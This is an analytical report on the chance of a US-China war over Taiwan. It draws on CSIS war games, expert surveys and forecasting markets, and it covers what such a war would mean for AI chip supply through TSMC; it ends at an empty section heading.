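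China has lived with DPP presidents since 2016 without attacking, though one American official told Reuters that if the DPP wins again, "2028 becomes pretty sporty". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026) gives two more reasons for calm: Beijing can still hope the KMT will return to power, because the party kept Taipei and New Taipei, and a confident Lai has less need to stir up disputes with China to win votes. Lai also shows no sign of formally declaring independence, which would be far more dangerous than another DPP victory because a 2005 Chinese law requires the use of "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes.

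In October 2026, Liu argued in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that China's behaviour doesn't fit an imminent attack. Liu grew up in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, when people there expected war. The government is now building railways, industrial parks and an airport there, three kilometres from an island that Taiwan controls, and it subsidises companies that hire young Taiwanese. Liu takes this as evidence of a patient strategy of economic integration combined with military pressure. He also noted that Taiwan was not among the main topics when Xi visited Washington in September.

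The building boom is evidence that officials in Fujian expect peace, but it is weaker evidence of Xi's plans. Russia and its European partners finished Nord Stream 2, a roughly $11 billion gas pipeline to Germany, five months before Russia invaded Ukraine. China's military could also use the railways and airports to move troops.

Michael DeSombre, the senior American diplomat for East Asia, said in October that investors were "overpricing the risk" of a conflict over Taiwan by 2027. He called Xi a rational actor who would not attack if he saw that an attack would fail or have severe consequences (Taipei Times, *Strait war risk exaggerated*, 2026). DeSombre's claim is hard to check against share prices or insurance rates, because both include extra compensation for bearing risk. Part of his job is also to reassure investors.

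Prediction markets are easier to interpret because their contracts pay $1 if an event happens by a certain date, so a price of 5 cents implies roughly a 5% chance. But these prices tend to be too high for unlikely events. Suppose a contract on an invasion within a year costs 5 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 1%. To bet against the invasion, the trader must tie up 95 cents for a year to make an expected profit of about 4 cents. A safe bond pays about as much, so few people bother to correct the price. DeSombre could therefore be right that such prices exaggerate the risk, even if he is wrong about why Beijing holds back.

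### What form force would take

The mildest option is a quarantine, in which China's coast guard stops and inspects ships bound for Taiwan and calls this law enforcement. Swift explained that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war under international law, and that China could call its action a quarantine because it regards Taiwan as its own territory. China has already moved in this direction. In August 2026 a coast guard cutter, a research vessel and a fishing boat that doubles as a militia vessel appeared more than 30 nautical miles off Taiwan's east coast. Taiwan's defence ministry said China was using law enforcement and research as pretexts to create an impression of authority over those waters.

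China could also seize one of the small islands that Taiwan holds, or bombard Taiwan with missiles until it gives in. Taking a small island would be easy but might push Taiwan closer to the United States. Bombardment might not work. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power grid every winter since 2022, and Ukraine has kept fighting.

The best public evidence on the two largest options, invasion and blockade, comes from war games at CSIS, in which teams of experts play the two sides and written rules decide the result of each battle. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, 2023) reports 24 runs of a game in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games covered three to four weeks of fighting. The rules drew on past battles and on estimates of how often each weapon would hit (Vermilion China, *CSIS Wargame Analysis*).

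In most runs of the CSIS war game, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the Chinese invasion. China's fleet was its weak point, because troops ashore couldn't keep fighting without supplies from the sea. China won the run in which Taiwan fought alone. That run was an exception, since the United States was heavily involved in all but one of the 22 runs that CSIS had planned by August 2022, according to Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*.

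CSIS then ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 2028 for *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025). In 21 of them, the researchers fixed how far each side would escalate. China's four levels ranged from boarding ships without opening fire to attacking American forces and Taiwan itself, while the four for Taiwan and the United States ranged from Taiwan defending only its own waters to the United States bombing the Chinese mainland. In the other five games, the players could choose to escalate or back down. The researchers tracked ships, cargo and electricity each week for up to 20 weeks.

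Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. In every scenario its natural gas ran out in about ten days, and without new supplies its coal ran out in seven weeks and its oil in 20 weeks. Taiwan could defeat a blockade by coast guard ships, but it struggled against even a limited military effort. When China used submarines and mines, it destroyed 40% of the ships bound for Taiwan, even though Taiwan fought as hard as it could and the United States resupplied it with weapons. A blockade was also a poor first step towards an invasion, because it alerted other countries and used up ships and aircraft China would need later.

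Beijing may therefore have to choose between starting slowly and attacking at full strength. A quarantine is less dangerous at first, but it gives the United States and Japan time to prepare. The official who spoke to Reuters believed that China had learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that any invasion must be fast. If so, China is more likely to avoid open violence or go straight to a large attack than to escalate gradually. A quarantine could still escalate if Taiwan fired on the ships enforcing it.

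### Whether the United States would fight

No treaty obliges the United States to defend Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires it to supply defensive weapons and to treat threats to the island as a matter of "grave concern". Presidents have usually refused to say whether American forces would defend the island, a policy called strategic ambiguity. Joe Biden said several times that they would, though his staff said each time that the policy had not changed.

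Trump has returned to ambiguity. He said Xi asked him in Beijing in May 2026 whether he would defend Taiwan, and he replied, "I don't talk about it" (2paragraphs' *Trump Says He Dodged Xi's China-Taiwan Question* (2026)). Chinese officials said Xi warned him at the same summit of "clashes and even conflicts" if the two countries mishandled the issue. Trump then told Fox News that a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan was "a very good negotiating chip", according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). Congress had approved the package in January, but Trump had not approved it by October.

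Other signs suggest that the commitment remains. In December 2025 Trump approved a separate arms package worth $11 billion, and China responded with live-fire drills around the island. In June he said he was still willing to speak to Lai by phone, despite Chinese warnings (Madhani and Price, *Trump keeps the door open to a call with Taiwan's president*, 2026). Taiwan's representative in Washington said that month that he had seen no change in American policy (Arab News, *Taiwan needs US weapons for self-defense as threat from China grows*, 2026). In October Taiwanese officials expected the Pentagon to place two advisers inside Taiwan's defence ministry.

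None of this settles what a president would do in a crisis. Defending Taiwan would risk war with a nuclear power, which the United States refused to do for Ukraine. But Taiwan matters more to American power in Asia than Ukraine does, and it makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Sending weapons without troops would also be harder than in Ukraine, which receives supplies across land borders, because ships bound for Taiwan would have to get past the Chinese navy. In the CSIS games, once China used military force in a blockade, the United States had to fight or let Taiwan give in.

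Whether the United States fought would depend partly on how China attacked. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, said at the CSIS event that it would be hard to build a coalition against a blockade, because many countries in the region could reroute their ships. A missile attack on American bases in Japan or Guam would almost certainly bring the United States into the war. China's generals most want to avoid a war with the United States, but sparing the bases would leave American forces free to attack the invasion fleet.

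The war with Iran has used up about half of America's pre-war stock of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down missiles, and about a third of its Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. CSIS's later *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put the remaining stock at under 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors. Some important missiles take three to four years to produce, as CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* notes, so the shortage will last well beyond 2027.

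Farley saw no obvious reason to expect a Chinese attack in 2027, which puts him close to Liu and DeSombre on the date. But he thought America's position in Asia might be more vulnerable than at any time in recent history. Besides the missiles and the ships sent to the Middle East, he pointed to trade disputes that have strained relations with Japan and South Korea. Such vulnerability weakens DeSombre's argument, because DeSombre expects Xi to hold back only as long as the likely losses from an attack look too great.

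Paparo disagreed that the Iran war had made China harder to deter. He said that anti-ship missiles matter most in a war over Taiwan and that the United States had kept nearly all of its own. Altman added that the United States may have fired some at Iran, though apparently not many. The aircraft carrier *George Washington* had also returned from the Middle East to the Pacific by early December.

Paparo and Farley can both be right. The United States still has the missiles to sink an invasion fleet, but it has fewer interceptors to protect the bases that many of its aircraft would fly from. Poorly protected air bases were already one of its main weaknesses in the CSIS games. The shortage would probably do more to increase American losses than to reduce the chance of victory. A president who expected higher losses might be less willing to fight, and a Chinese leader might know that.

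### Whether the fighting would stay limited

The losses in the games were well above the threshold for a great-power war. In the main version of the invasion game, the United States lost 270 combat aircraft and 17 ships, and China lost 155 aircraft and 138 ships, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023). CSIS also estimated 7,000 Chinese casualties on land, about a third of them dead, and another 15,000 soldiers lost at sea, about half of them dead. Those estimates add up to nearly 10,000 Chinese deaths, not counting Taiwanese, American or Japanese deaths. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, according to The National Interest's *U.S.-China War over Taiwan*, and each carrier has a crew of several thousand.

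Blockades were less deadly, but almost all caused casualties, and even some of the milder ones caused thousands. In one run with fixed limits, China attacked ships at sea while the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys. After 20 weeks Taiwan had its electricity back, but each side had lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and Taiwan and the United States had also lost more than 100 merchant ships. Two of the five games without limits ended in a general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Most players were reluctant to escalate, but they answered each of the other side's moves with a slightly stronger one.

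The United States and China have shown restraint in some past crises. In 1958 China shelled Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island a few kilometres from the mainland, and tried to cut off its supplies. American warships escorted Taiwanese supply ships most of the way, and Mao Zedong ordered his gunners not to fire on the Americans. The island held out, and the United States and China did not fight. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, but the two governments settled the dispute within weeks.

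China was much weaker in both cases, and in 1958 it had no nuclear weapons. The first case still shows that American ships can challenge a Chinese blockade without starting a war. The challenge worked because both sides tightly controlled who could fire, which would be harder with hundreds of ships, submarines and drones. Farley thinks a war between the United States and China would be almost impossible to contain. That seems too strong for a small clash over one convoy, but plausible once either side has sunk a large warship or bombed the other's territory.

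**Limits of the war games.** Five games, two of which led to general war, are too few to estimate the chance of escalation precisely. Even if they were a fair sample of real crises, a standard calculation would put the true rate anywhere between about 5% and 85%. They aren't a fair sample, because the players were mostly American experts, had no lives at stake, and knew that the researchers were studying escalation. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick, who designed a similar game for members of Congress, told the members in writing that such exercises are "not intended to be predictive".

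The games also take the most important political decisions as given. CSIS assumed in its blockade study that China had decided to act and that Taiwan would resist, so the results don't show how likely either is. It also excluded nuclear weapons, which it examined in a separate series of games published in 2024. In those games, the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing, so the most dangerous moment could come when the United States is winning the conventional war. War games are more useful for finding weaknesses, such as Taiwan's ten-day supply of gas, than for estimating the chance of war.

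### Multiplying the links

The table below illustrates how the links combine over the five years from 2027 to 2031. The values are assumptions chosen to cover a reasonable range of views, and no study has measured them. Each value applies only if the links above it have already happened. The last column shows how the chance of a great-power war changes when one link moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

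| Link | Low | Middle | High | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China starts a quarantine, blockade, bombardment or invasion | 5% | 12% | 25% | 1.2% to 5.8% |
| The action is, or becomes, a military attack or blockade | 40% | 55% | 70% | 2.0% to 3.5% |
| American forces fight Chinese forces | 40% | 60% | 80% | 1.8% to 3.7% |
| The fighting passes 1,000 battle deaths | 50% | 70% | 90% | 2.0% to 3.6% |

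The chance of war is about 2.8% with every link at its middle value (0.12 × 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.7), 0.4% with every link at its low value, and about 13% with every link at its high value. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that China will use force against Taiwan by the end of 2031, but accepts the middle values for the other links, would put the chance of a great-power war over the island at about 6%.

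Beijing's decision is the largest source of uncertainty in the answer. Its high estimate is five times its low one, while the high estimate for each of the other links is at most about twice the low one. The range is wide because the decision depends largely on what Xi believes about his army, Taiwan's politics and the American president. War games provide little evidence about any of these and mainly help estimate the last link, where the uncertainty affects the answer less.

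Multiplying the probabilities can also mislead, because the links affect each other. If Beijing became convinced that the United States was losing interest in Taiwan, the chance that American forces would fight might fall from 60% to 40%, while the chance that China uses force might rise from 12% to 18%. These changes would cancel out, leaving the chance of a great-power war at 2.8%, but an attack on Taiwan would be 50% more likely. A stronger American promise to defend Taiwan could prevent an attack. But if China attacked anyway, its generals would have more reason to hit American bases on the first day.

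## What experts and forecasters estimate, and how far to trust them

Published estimates of the chance of a great-power war vary widely. In 2022 one group of forecasters put the chance at 23.5% for the rest of the century, while 41% of the experts in a survey published in 2026 expected a world war within ten years. The gap comes partly from comparing different events over different periods, and partly from treating the share of experts who expect a war as the probability of one.

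### What the expert surveys measure

In late 2024 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked 357 strategists and forecasters whether there would be another world war by 2035, meaning a war among great powers on several fronts. Forty per cent said yes (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2035*, 2025). A year later the Council asked 447 people the same question about 2036. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 40% said yes, and IFLScience gave the exact share as 41.2%. Of those who said yes, 43% expected the war to start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25% in Eastern Europe and 13% in the Middle East.

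The 40% is the share of these experts who answered yes, not their estimate of the chance of a world war. The Council asked a yes-or-no question, and a careful respondent says yes only if the chance seems higher than 50%. Answering this way, all 447 people would have said yes if they had each put the chance at 60%, and none would have if they had each put it at 30%.

If 40% of respondents answer yes, the average probability across all respondents could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. It would be near 20% if those who said yes put the probability just above 50% and everyone else put it at zero, and near 70% if those who said yes were certain and everyone else was just below 50%. Some people may also say yes only because they are worried, so the true average could be below 20%.

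The Atlantic Council drew the respondents from its own network. In the later survey, about half were American, about three-quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50. In his introduction to the series in *Global Foresight 2036*, Peter Engelke wrote that its purpose is to provoke deeper thinking and that the future is impossible to predict.

Another pair of answers suggests that the results depend heavily on the format. In the first survey, 48% expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. In the second, only 22% did, although the share expecting a world war had hardly changed. No event in 2025 obviously halved the danger of nuclear use, so a change in the question or the sample more likely explains the drop.

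The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York, runs a yearly survey that looks only 12 months ahead. For Stares's *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (2025), it wrote to about 15,000 American officials, academics and other experts in November 2025, and about 620 replied. They rated the likelihood of 30 possible crises as high, moderate (an even chance) or low. Two of the crises rated moderate could lead to a great-power war: a severe crisis over Taiwan involving the United States, and armed clashes between Russia and a NATO country. The respondents rated an armed confrontation in the South China Sea as unlikely.

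The Council on Foreign Relations read the Taiwan result as a chance of 50% or more, which probably overstates what the respondents believed. "Low" meant improbable to highly unlikely, so for someone who put the chance at 35%, "low" sounded too dismissive and the next rating up was too high. A moderate rating for the whole group could also hide a split between people who answered high and low. The Stimson Center left China and Taiwan off its own list of top risks for 2026 because it thought tensions were unlikely to rise that far after Trump and Xi had met. No severe crisis over Taiwan had occurred by early December. The survey asked about crises and clashes, most of which end without a war.

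### Estimates given as probabilities

In the summer of 2024, Zelikow put the chance of "worldwide warfare" at 20% to 30%, according to Aylward and colleagues. The phrase could include connected regional wars in which no great power fights another, so his figure is hard to compare with the others.

80,000 Hours is much more exact about what its estimate covers. Its "one in three" chance before 2050 is rounded from about 30%, and it includes any conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. A border war between China and India would count. A third world war or the widespread use of nuclear weapons would count too, but 80,000 Hours considers these much less likely.

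In a 2015 survey by the Project for Study of the 21st Century, 50 experts gave median chances, over 20 years, of 20% for a conflict between NATO and Russia, 12.5% for China and India, and 10% for the United States and China. 80,000 Hours gives these numbers little weight because the project didn't say who the experts were, how it questioned them, how widely they disagreed or what would count as a conflict.

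Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events and can revise them at any time, has the largest collection of forecasts. About 3,300 people have answered its question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, and in September 2026 their combined forecast was 22%. To count, a war must kill more than 10 million people and involve countries with more than 30% of the world economy or more than half the world's population.

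That forecast has barely moved in four years. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a blog's round-up of forecasts, recorded a rise from 20% to 22% in the spring of 2022, and the Metaculus forecast was 25% in June 2026. But less time now remains before 2050, so the 22% should have fallen to 19% by now if the forecasters' view of the yearly risk had stayed the same. Either they have become slightly more worried or many of them have stopped paying attention to the question.

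Other questions on the site cover particular pairs of countries. TomL's *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) stood at 15% in November 2025, with 575 forecasters. To count, a war must cause at least 1,000 battle deaths within a calendar year. If the risk is steady over time, that forecast implies about 8.5% over five years, three times the 2.8% implied by the middle values for a Taiwan war. Stevens's *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021) also stood at 13.5% in November 2025. Havlickova's *Will there be a China-Russia war by 2035?* stood at 1.5% in January 2025.

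In October 2024, 36 people answering Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* put the chance at 10%. A war before AGI arrives would also count, so the figure doesn't show how much AGI adds to the risk.

Barnett's *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (2020) shows how a definition can go wrong. It counted a war between any two of the ten countries with the highest military spending. In March 2023 the median forecast was 2048. Metaculus then recorded the war as occurring on 21 April 2024, although no great power attacked another that day. This was probably because new spending figures published at about that time moved Ukraine into the top ten, so its war with Russia, already two years old, qualified. A replacement question defines great powers by their economy, population or permanent seat on the Security Council. Its 19 forecasters gave a median date of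 April 2045 and a one-in-four chance of war by July 2035.

### Clare's blended estimate

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, had earlier made an estimate that combines the constant-risk and durable-peace views. The risk is 2% a year on the constant-risk view, and he assumed that it is 80% lower, or 0.4% a year, on the durable-peace view.

He started by asking how plausible each view would seem to someone who didn't know how long the peace had lasted. He gave constant risk 65% and durable peace 35%, mainly because the world still consists of independent states with no government above them.

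The next step was to take account of the 77 years without a war. The chance of such a long peace is 21% under constant risk and 73% under durable peace (0.996^77). Multiplying each by its starting weight gives 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.137 for constant risk and 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.257 for durable peace. Dividing each by their total gives updated weights of 35% for constant risk and 65% for durable peace, the reverse of the starting weights.

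The forecast averages the two views using these new weights. The chance of at least one war in the next 77 years is 79% under the constant-risk view and 27% under the durable-peace view, which gives a weighted average of 45%. Over ten years, the chances are 18% and 4%, and the weighted average is about 9%. The four additional years of peace since 2022 make almost no difference to these estimates.

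The result is fairly stable when the starting weights change. With 80% of the weight on constant risk, the chance of war by 2100 rises to 55% and the ten-year chance to about 12%. With 40% of the weight there, they fall to 35% and 6%. The assumption that lasting changes cut the risk by 80% matters about as much, and no one has measured the actual reduction. The ten-year chance would be 14% if those changes had only halved the risk and 6% if they had cut it by 95%.

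A more basic problem is that the starting weights may already reflect the long peace. Clare tried to forget the length of the peace but keep everything else he knew about nuclear weapons, trade and democracy. Scholars developed many of their arguments about these factors to explain the peace, so anyone who finds the arguments convincing and then updates on the 77 years may be counting the same fact twice. Clare acknowledged that the method was imperfect, but thought the answer was probably still useful.

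His 2% also comes from the count of general wars, although the forecast is for any great-power war. Using the rate for all wars between major powers since 1816, about 5% a year, and dating the peace from the end of the Korean War gives a similar answer. At 5% a year, 73 years of peace is so unlikely that the hypothesis that the risk stayed constant gets only 8% of the weight. If durable peace again means that the risk fell by 80%, to 1% a year, the chance of war over ten years is 12%. Starting from a much higher historical rate therefore changes the forecast less than one might expect, because the long peace is stronger evidence that the higher rate no longer applies.

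### The estimates on a ten-year scale

If the chance of an event over *n* years is *P*, and the risk is the same every year, the chance over ten years is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(10/*n*). For example, the 80,000 Hours estimate of 30% over about 27 years becomes 1 − 0.7^(10/27), or 12%. Five members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, discussed Clare's numbers and made their own estimate, which is also in the table.

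| Source and date | Event | Original estimate | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Great-power war by 2100 | 23.5% | 3% |
| Survey of 50 experts, 2015 | US–China conflict within 20 years | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | US–Russia war before 2050 | 13.5% | 6% |
| Clare, 2022 | Great-power war by 2100 | 45% | 9% |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | World war with over 10 million deaths before 2050 | 22% | 10% |
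| Survey of 50 experts, 2015 | NATO–Russia conflict within 20 years | 20% | 11% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2023 | War between any of the US, China, Russia and India before 2050 | 30% | 12% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | US–China war before 2035 | 15% | 16% |
| Metaculus, June 2023 | China–India war before 2035 | 19% | 17% |
| Metaculus, replacement question | War on a wider list of great powers | 25% by July 2035 | About 25% |
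| Zelikow, 2024 | "Worldwide warfare", mainly by 2027 | 20–30% | At least 20–30% |
| Atlantic Council, 2024 and 2025 | World war within ten years | 40% and 41% said yes | Unknown; roughly 20–70% |

Clare's row uses his two yearly rates directly. The formula would give only 7%, because it spreads the risk evenly over the century. In his model the expected risk is highest at the start, since each peaceful decade makes the durable-peace view more likely. The same effect means 3% is probably slightly too low for Samotsvety. Zelikow's figure can't be scaled up in this way, because he thought most of the danger would come in the first three years.

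Forecasts with similar numbers in the last column can still disagree widely. Clare gives a 9% chance of a great-power war of any size, and Metaculus gives a 10% chance of a war that kills more than 10 million people. If half of all great-power wars grew that large, the Metaculus figure would imply a 20% chance of a great-power war. 80,000 Hours noted that Clare's method gives 22% by 2050, in line with the Metaculus forecast for a third world war, but the two figures describe different events.

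Some of the forecasts also contradict each other. In November 2025 Metaculus users put the chance of a war between the United States and China at 15% both before 2035 and before 2050, which implies no risk in the 15 years between. In March 2023 they gave 31% to a nuclear detonation other than a test before 2035, and the same 31% to a detonation in war by 2050. Different people answer each question, and few of them seem to compare the answers. Samotsvety gave 25% to a war at least as bad as the Second World War, slightly more than its 23.5% for any great-power war, though its members were unsure whether the worse war had to be between great powers.

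80,000 Hours also cites forecasts that are hard to reconcile with its own estimate. In June 2023, those forecasts put the chance of war before 2035 at 17% for the United States and China and 19% for China and India. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these wars is 33%. That is higher than the 30% that 80,000 Hours gives for all pairs of great powers over a period 15 years longer.

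### How well people have forecast wars

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known test of political forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts over almost two decades. On average, the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Those who explained the world through one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field. That is a reason to be cautious about anyone who derives a date for war from a single theory of rising or declining powers.

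Tetlock later found that some volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, were consistently accurate, but most questions in those tournaments covered a year or less. Longer forecasts are harder to study because researchers must wait years for the results. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and his co-authors examined predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to borders.

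The researchers then recalculated the scores for alternative histories. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Whether an expert looks accurate on these subjects can therefore depend on a single event that happened not to occur.

Forecasters predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fairly well once the preparations were visible. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) shows that the site's probability of an invasion in 2022 rose from 35% on 12 December 2021 to 52% on 18 January, 65% on 12 February and 89% on 22 February, two days before the attack. Many commentators still doubted that Russia would invade when the forecast passed 50%.

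Other forecasting sites were slower. Insight Prediction, where people had bet nearly $400,000 on the question, was at only 78% on the eve of the invasion, according to *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). Manifold, which uses play money, was at 36% ten days before the attack and barely reached 50%.

Metaculus users were much less accurate about the scale of the war and what would happen next. On 11 February they gave Russian troops only an 8% chance of entering Kyiv that year, but by the end of the month Russian troops were fighting in the city's outskirts. In March, forecasters overestimated Russia's advance. They gave a 53% chance that at least three of six large Ukrainian cities would fall by 1 June, and cut it to 5% within a month, according to *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*.

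The forecast of the invasion improved because Russia was visibly massing troops and American officials were publishing intelligence. A forecaster in 2026 has no comparable evidence about whether there will be a war in 2034.

**Iran in 2025 and 2026.** In late 2024, just over a third of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected Israel and Iran to fight a direct war by 2035, and the two countries fought one in June 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' experts did better that November, giving renewed fighting between them an even chance in 2026. It began on 28 February 2026. The survey had described the possible conflict as one between Iran and Israel, though its high impact rating implied that the United States would probably respond with force. The experts also rated American strikes on Venezuela as likely, and these came in January 2026.

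These are reasonable results, but they concern countries that had fought or threatened each other in the previous few months. They show that experts can recognise a dangerous situation. A respondent who had assumed that recent conflicts would resume would have scored just as well.

### Why great-power forecasts remain untested

Forecasters earn a reputation by answering many questions and checking how often they were right. Nobody can do this for great-power wars, because there hasn't been one since forecasting sites began. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 3%. Ten years of peace would be only 1.2 times as likely if the first were right as if the second were. It would take about 147 years of peace for that ratio to reach 20.

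A good record on other questions still shows that a forecaster pays attention to past frequencies, changes their mind when the facts change and doesn't confuse what is frightening with what is likely. But someone whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time may not be able to tell a 1% annual risk from a 3% one. Over a decade, those risks grow to 10% and 26%, a gap that covers most of the range in the table. Forecasters also have little incentive to be careful about 2050, since they will wait more than 20 years for a score.

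### Disagreements about definitions and about the world

The estimated chance of a conflict between the United States and China changes about threefold depending on how severe the conflict must be to count. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave a 44.5% chance that fighting between the two countries would kill at least 100 people before 2050, compared with the 15% for a war. If both figures are right, about two in three such clashes would stop short of war.

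The choice of which countries count as great powers affects the estimate somewhat less. Combining the Metaculus forecasts for the three pairs among the United States, Russia and China gives a ten-year chance of about 22%, if the risks are independent. Adding a war between China and India raises it to about 35%.

Even forecasts of roughly the same event, a direct war among these powers, differ widely. Over ten years, Samotsvety estimates the chance at about 3%, Clare estimates 9%, and the combined Metaculus forecasts give 22%. This sevenfold gap mostly reflects disagreement about whether the changes since 1945 have made war much less likely and whether the present is unusually dangerous.

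Changing only the answers to those two questions in Clare's model reproduces nearly the whole range of estimates. Someone who is sure that the peace is durable and isn't especially worried about the present would get a ten-year chance of 4%, close to Samotsvety's estimate. Someone who keeps Clare's weights but thinks the coming decade is three times as dangerous as normal would get 23%, close to Metaculus's.

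## What a great-power war would do to AI development

Even at the lower estimates, a great-power war is likely enough to matter for anyone planning AI development over the next decade. Such a war could speed up or slow down AI development. Governments at war spend freely on technology that might help them win, and in the Second World War that spending produced the atomic bomb, radar and mass-produced penicillin. But a war over Taiwan would cut off the factories that make nearly all the chips AI runs on.

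### From chip design to data centre

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most AI chips but don't manufacture them. A chip factory, or fab, prints the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer, in hundreds of steps that take about three months. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips. It needs machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other factories, mostly in South Korea, make the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC then mounts processors and memory close together and wires them into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, build these units into machines for data centres.

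A shortage at any step delays all the others. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, depends on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD's rival system relies on at least five Taiwanese companies for packaging and assembly, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 22 November 2026 that Taiwan makes 97% of the world's high-end chips (徐, 2026, *美財長點名台灣！全球97%高階晶片在台製造 示警戰略脆弱性*). The exact share depends on which chips count as high-end, since Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips elsewhere. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, TSMC has more than 90% of its total capacity and 87% of its employees in Taiwan.

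The main exception is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. Its first fab has made chips of the 4-nanometre generation in volume since late 2024, and in 2026 it is making more than 100 million chips for Apple, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If a wafer yields 500 phone-sized chips, Apple's order takes 200,000 wafers, which is only about 1% of TSMC's 2025 capacity of more than 17 million wafers, counting those for older types of chip. A wafer yields far fewer of the largest AI processors, about 60.

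TSMC won't produce the newer 3-nanometre chips in volume in Arizona until the second half of 2027. It expects a third fab to produce still newer chips by the end of the decade. It broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date.

Arizona's chip packaging is further behind than its chipmaking. TrendForce reported that Nvidia's first Arizona-made chips had to go back to Taiwan to be packaged. TSMC started early work on an Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and plans to open one by 2029 (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*). If war came before then, TSMC could make processors in Arizona but would have no plant of its own there to package them.

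Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip business by 2029. Taiwan's economy minister replied that TSMC was building or planning 16 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, a number he said the United States could never match (TechNews, *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到*, 2026). Investors quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) expected about 20% of TSMC's capacity to be outside Taiwan by 2028 and the United States to have 30% of the most advanced capacity by 2030. A war in 2031 would therefore do less damage to the chip supply than one in 2027, but most of the supply would still be at risk.

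Taiwan's fabs need constant power, so an energy shortage could also stop them even if no missile hit them. In the CSIS blockade games, the island's natural gas ran out in about ten days. Former Intel head Pat Gelsinger warned in July 2026 that an interruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry said the supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

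### What a war or blockade would cost

The most widely cited estimates come from Bloomberg Economics, which in February 2026 put the first-year cost of a US-China war over Taiwan at about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP (republished in Insurance Journal, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* gives the losses by country as 40% of GDP in Taiwan, 23% in South Korea, 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States. Bloomberg's earlier estimates, quoted in MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), were $10 trillion for a war and $5 trillion for a blockade.

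The estimates combine lost chip supplies with disrupted shipping, sanctions, tariffs and falling financial markets. Chips account for a large part of the damage because many other products contain them. Industries that directly use chips produce 5.6% of the world's economic output, or nearly $6 trillion, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*.

These figures are only as reliable as the scenarios behind them, and there is no comparable event to check them against. They also understate the effect on AI, since the United States could lose 6.6% of its GDP and more than 80% of its new AI chips in the same year.

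China's AI companies depend less on Taiwan than American ones do, because American export controls have already cut them off from many of the best chips. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule against using foreign fabs for advanced chips. It also describes the American lead in AI as a matter of months, so a war could wipe out that lead if it cut America's chip supply more than China's. China would have problems too, though, because its chipmakers still use foreign machines, parts and materials.

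### How much AI could progress on the chips that remain

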